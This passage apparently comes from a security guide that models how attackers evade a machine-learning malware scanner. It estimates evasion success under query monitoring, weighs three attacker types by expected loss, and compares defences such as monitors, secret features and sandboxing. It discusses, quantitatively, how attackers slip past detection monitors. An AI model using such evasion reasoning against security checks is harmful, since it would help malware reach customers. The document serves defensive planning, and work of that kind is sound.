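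Rashid and Such report that MalProtect lowered the evasion rate by more than 80% on Android and Windows malware, and that an attacker who knew how it worked did not achieve significant evasion. They simulated ordinary traffic with randomly chosen programs, which probably contain fewer near-copies than real email does, so the system might raise more false alarms when deployed.

Memory is another limit. Their versions stored 10,000 queries, although a defender with more storage could keep more. If the invented scanner received 200,000 attachments a day, also an invented figure, 10,000 would cover only 72 minutes, so an attacker who sent one variant every two hours would never have two in memory at once.

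The attacks also differ greatly in the number of queries they need. Lee and colleagues note that label-only attacks on image models often need up to tens of thousands of similar queries, whereas the Android attacker needed only a few. If a monitor flagged one submission in 1,000 (an invented rate), it would almost certainly catch an attacker who made 10,000 submissions, but would have only a 0.4% chance of catching one who made four. It could not detect the practice attempts of an attacker who used the offline edition and submitted only the finished file.

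Randomising the detector is another way to make queries less useful to an attacker. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues built a system that answers each query with a random selection of small models, and tested it on synthetic data. But randomness can also help an attacker who has many targets. In an invented example, a file that passes a fifth of the time and is sent to five customers has a 67% chance of reaching at least one of them.

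### Step 4: estimate the chance of success

The defender can now combine the chance that an attack works with the chance that nobody notices it. If $s$ is the success rate, $c$ the chance of catching each query and $n$ the number of queries, then:

$$P(\text{success without being noticed}) \approx s\,(1-c)^n$$

The Android experiment by McFadden and colleagues provides values for the success rate $s$ and the average number of queries $n$. An attacker with the right model type and features succeeded 96.6% of the time, using 3.6 queries on average. An attacker who had guessed the model type, features and training year wrong succeeded 73.0% of the time, using 8.5. Suppose each query has an independent chance $c$ of being noticed, with $c$ set to an invented 10%. The first attacker then goes unnoticed about 68% of the time and the second about 41%. Multiplying by the success rates gives roughly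 a 66% chance of succeeding unnoticed for the first attacker and 30% for the second.

Much of secrecy's apparent effect in these results, a cut in risk of more than half, comes from using an average of 8.5 queries that includes apps that never got through. By the earlier estimate, the successful apps took only about 4.2 queries on average, compared with 3.0 for the well-informed attacker. Only successful attempts matter here, so the estimates should use these lower numbers.

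| Assumption about monitoring ($c$ = 10%, invented) | Attacker guessed right | Attacker guessed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average queries over all apps | 66% | 30% |
| Average queries over successful apps | 70% | 47% |
| Monitor recognises one attacker in ten at once and never notices the others | 87% | 66% |

With the second method, ignorance lowers the risk by about 24 percentage points, almost exactly as much as it did without any monitoring.

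Even the second row uses an average where the calculation needs the whole distribution. In an invented example, half the successful attacks take one query and half take 7.4, which also averages 4.2. About 68% of them would go unnoticed, compared with 64% if they all took 4.2. The chance of going unnoticed rises more for the short attacks than it falls for the long ones, so using the average makes the attacker look weaker.

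The third row no longer assumes that the monitor's chances of catching each file are independent. A monitor that misses an attacker's first few files may miss all the others for the same reason. Real monitoring probably falls between independence and this extreme.

The formula assumes that an attacker who is caught gives up. If a new account costs $20 (an invented figure) and the vendor can't link it to the old one, the attacker continues, and the estimates move back towards 97% and 73%. The value of $s$ also comes from altered lists of Android features, not from working Windows programs sent by email.

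The result is most sensitive to the catch rate, which is the figure the vendor knows least about. With the simple method in the first row, a catch rate of 2% (invented) would give 90% and 61%, and one of 30% (invented) would give 27% and 4%. The vendor can measure the rate instead of guessing it by having its own testers probe the scanner from ordinary accounts and counting how many submissions the security team notices.

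### Step 5: choose three attackers and weigh them

Three attackers are enough to cover the main differences in knowledge and access. The first sees only labels and works by trial and error. The second has read the plug-in and the patent, so they know the features and the model type. The third has the offline edition and can practise without submitting anything.

The success rates for the first two attackers come from the second row of the last table. Using the wrong guesses from the Android experiment to represent trial and error is generous, because that attacker still had a surrogate model. The third attacker's figures are invented: a file that works every time in practice and a single 10% chance of being noticed.

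| Attacker | Serious attempts a year (invented) | Chance of success | Customers' loss per success (invented) | Expected yearly loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 100 | 47% | $5,000 | $235,000 | 28% |
| Knows the features | 10 | 70% | $20,000 | $140,000 | 17% |
| Holds the model | 1 | 90% | $500,000 | $450,000 | 55% |

The weight is each attacker's share of the total expected loss. The vendor can use it to decide which attacker to look at first. A defence is worth buying if it removes more loss than it costs. The vendor can then use the test ladder to check each defence at the matching level of attacker knowledge.

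#### Trial and error

Monitoring is worth most here. Without it, this attacker's success rate would be 73%, so monitoring prevents about $130,000 of loss a year if the attackers it catches give up. That would justify a monitor that compares submissions across all accounts and costs $100,000 a year (an invented figure). Hiding scores costs much less, and the defender should do it anyway.

The vendor should raise this attacker's weight if it finds trial accounts that receive mostly malware, or groups of accounts that submit versions of the same program. Finding neither is a reason to lower the weight only if the vendor noticed its own testers when they tried the same thing. Criminals could also be getting their labels from a private scanning service, which would never appear in the vendor's log.

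#### Knowledge of the features

This attacker already knows the feature list, and hiding information now won't change that. The right defence is to make the features harder for the attacker to change, starting with the vendor text. Where attackers can easily add content, the vendor should consider a monotonic model and measure the false alarms on its own traffic before switching.

The best evidence would come from malware that customers report after the scanner has passed it. If many of these files contain additions that do nothing useful but affect the scanner's features, somebody has probably studied those features. The case is stronger if rival products still detect the files, because changes tuned to one detector often fail against another. If the missed files are just new kinds of malware, the vendor should give this threat less weight and spend the money on fresher training data.

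#### Possession of the model

Monitoring saves only $50,000 a year here, because the attacker submits a single file. The vendor can do more by training a separate model for the offline edition. An attacker with a copy of that edition would then have only a surrogate for the main service, roughly like the second attacker, and their chance of success would fall from 90% to 70%. A secret key like Gmail's might lower it further, if the scanner's model still works on scrambled data. Neither change protects customers who use the offline edition.

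A second detector that runs each attachment in a sandbox would help all the customers, since the attacker can't learn how to get past it from the stolen model. If it caught 60% (an invented figure) of the files that the first detector missed, it would prevent $270,000 of the loss from this attacker and a similar share of the loss from the other two.

This attacker's weight is also the least certain. If such an attack happens once in ten years instead of every year (both rates are invented), the expected loss falls to $45,000 a year. The weights become 56% for trial and error, 33% for knowledge of the features and 11% for possession of the model, which completely changes the vendor's priorities. Evidence for a higher weight would include an offline customer that turns out not to exist, a copy of the edition for sale, or malware that passed on the first attempt with a very low score and no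 similar submissions before it.

A published or resold bypass would change two rows. The hundred trial-and-error attackers could then use the method of the one attacker who had the model, without learning how the scanner works. At a 90% success rate, their expected damage would rise from $235,000 to $450,000 a year.
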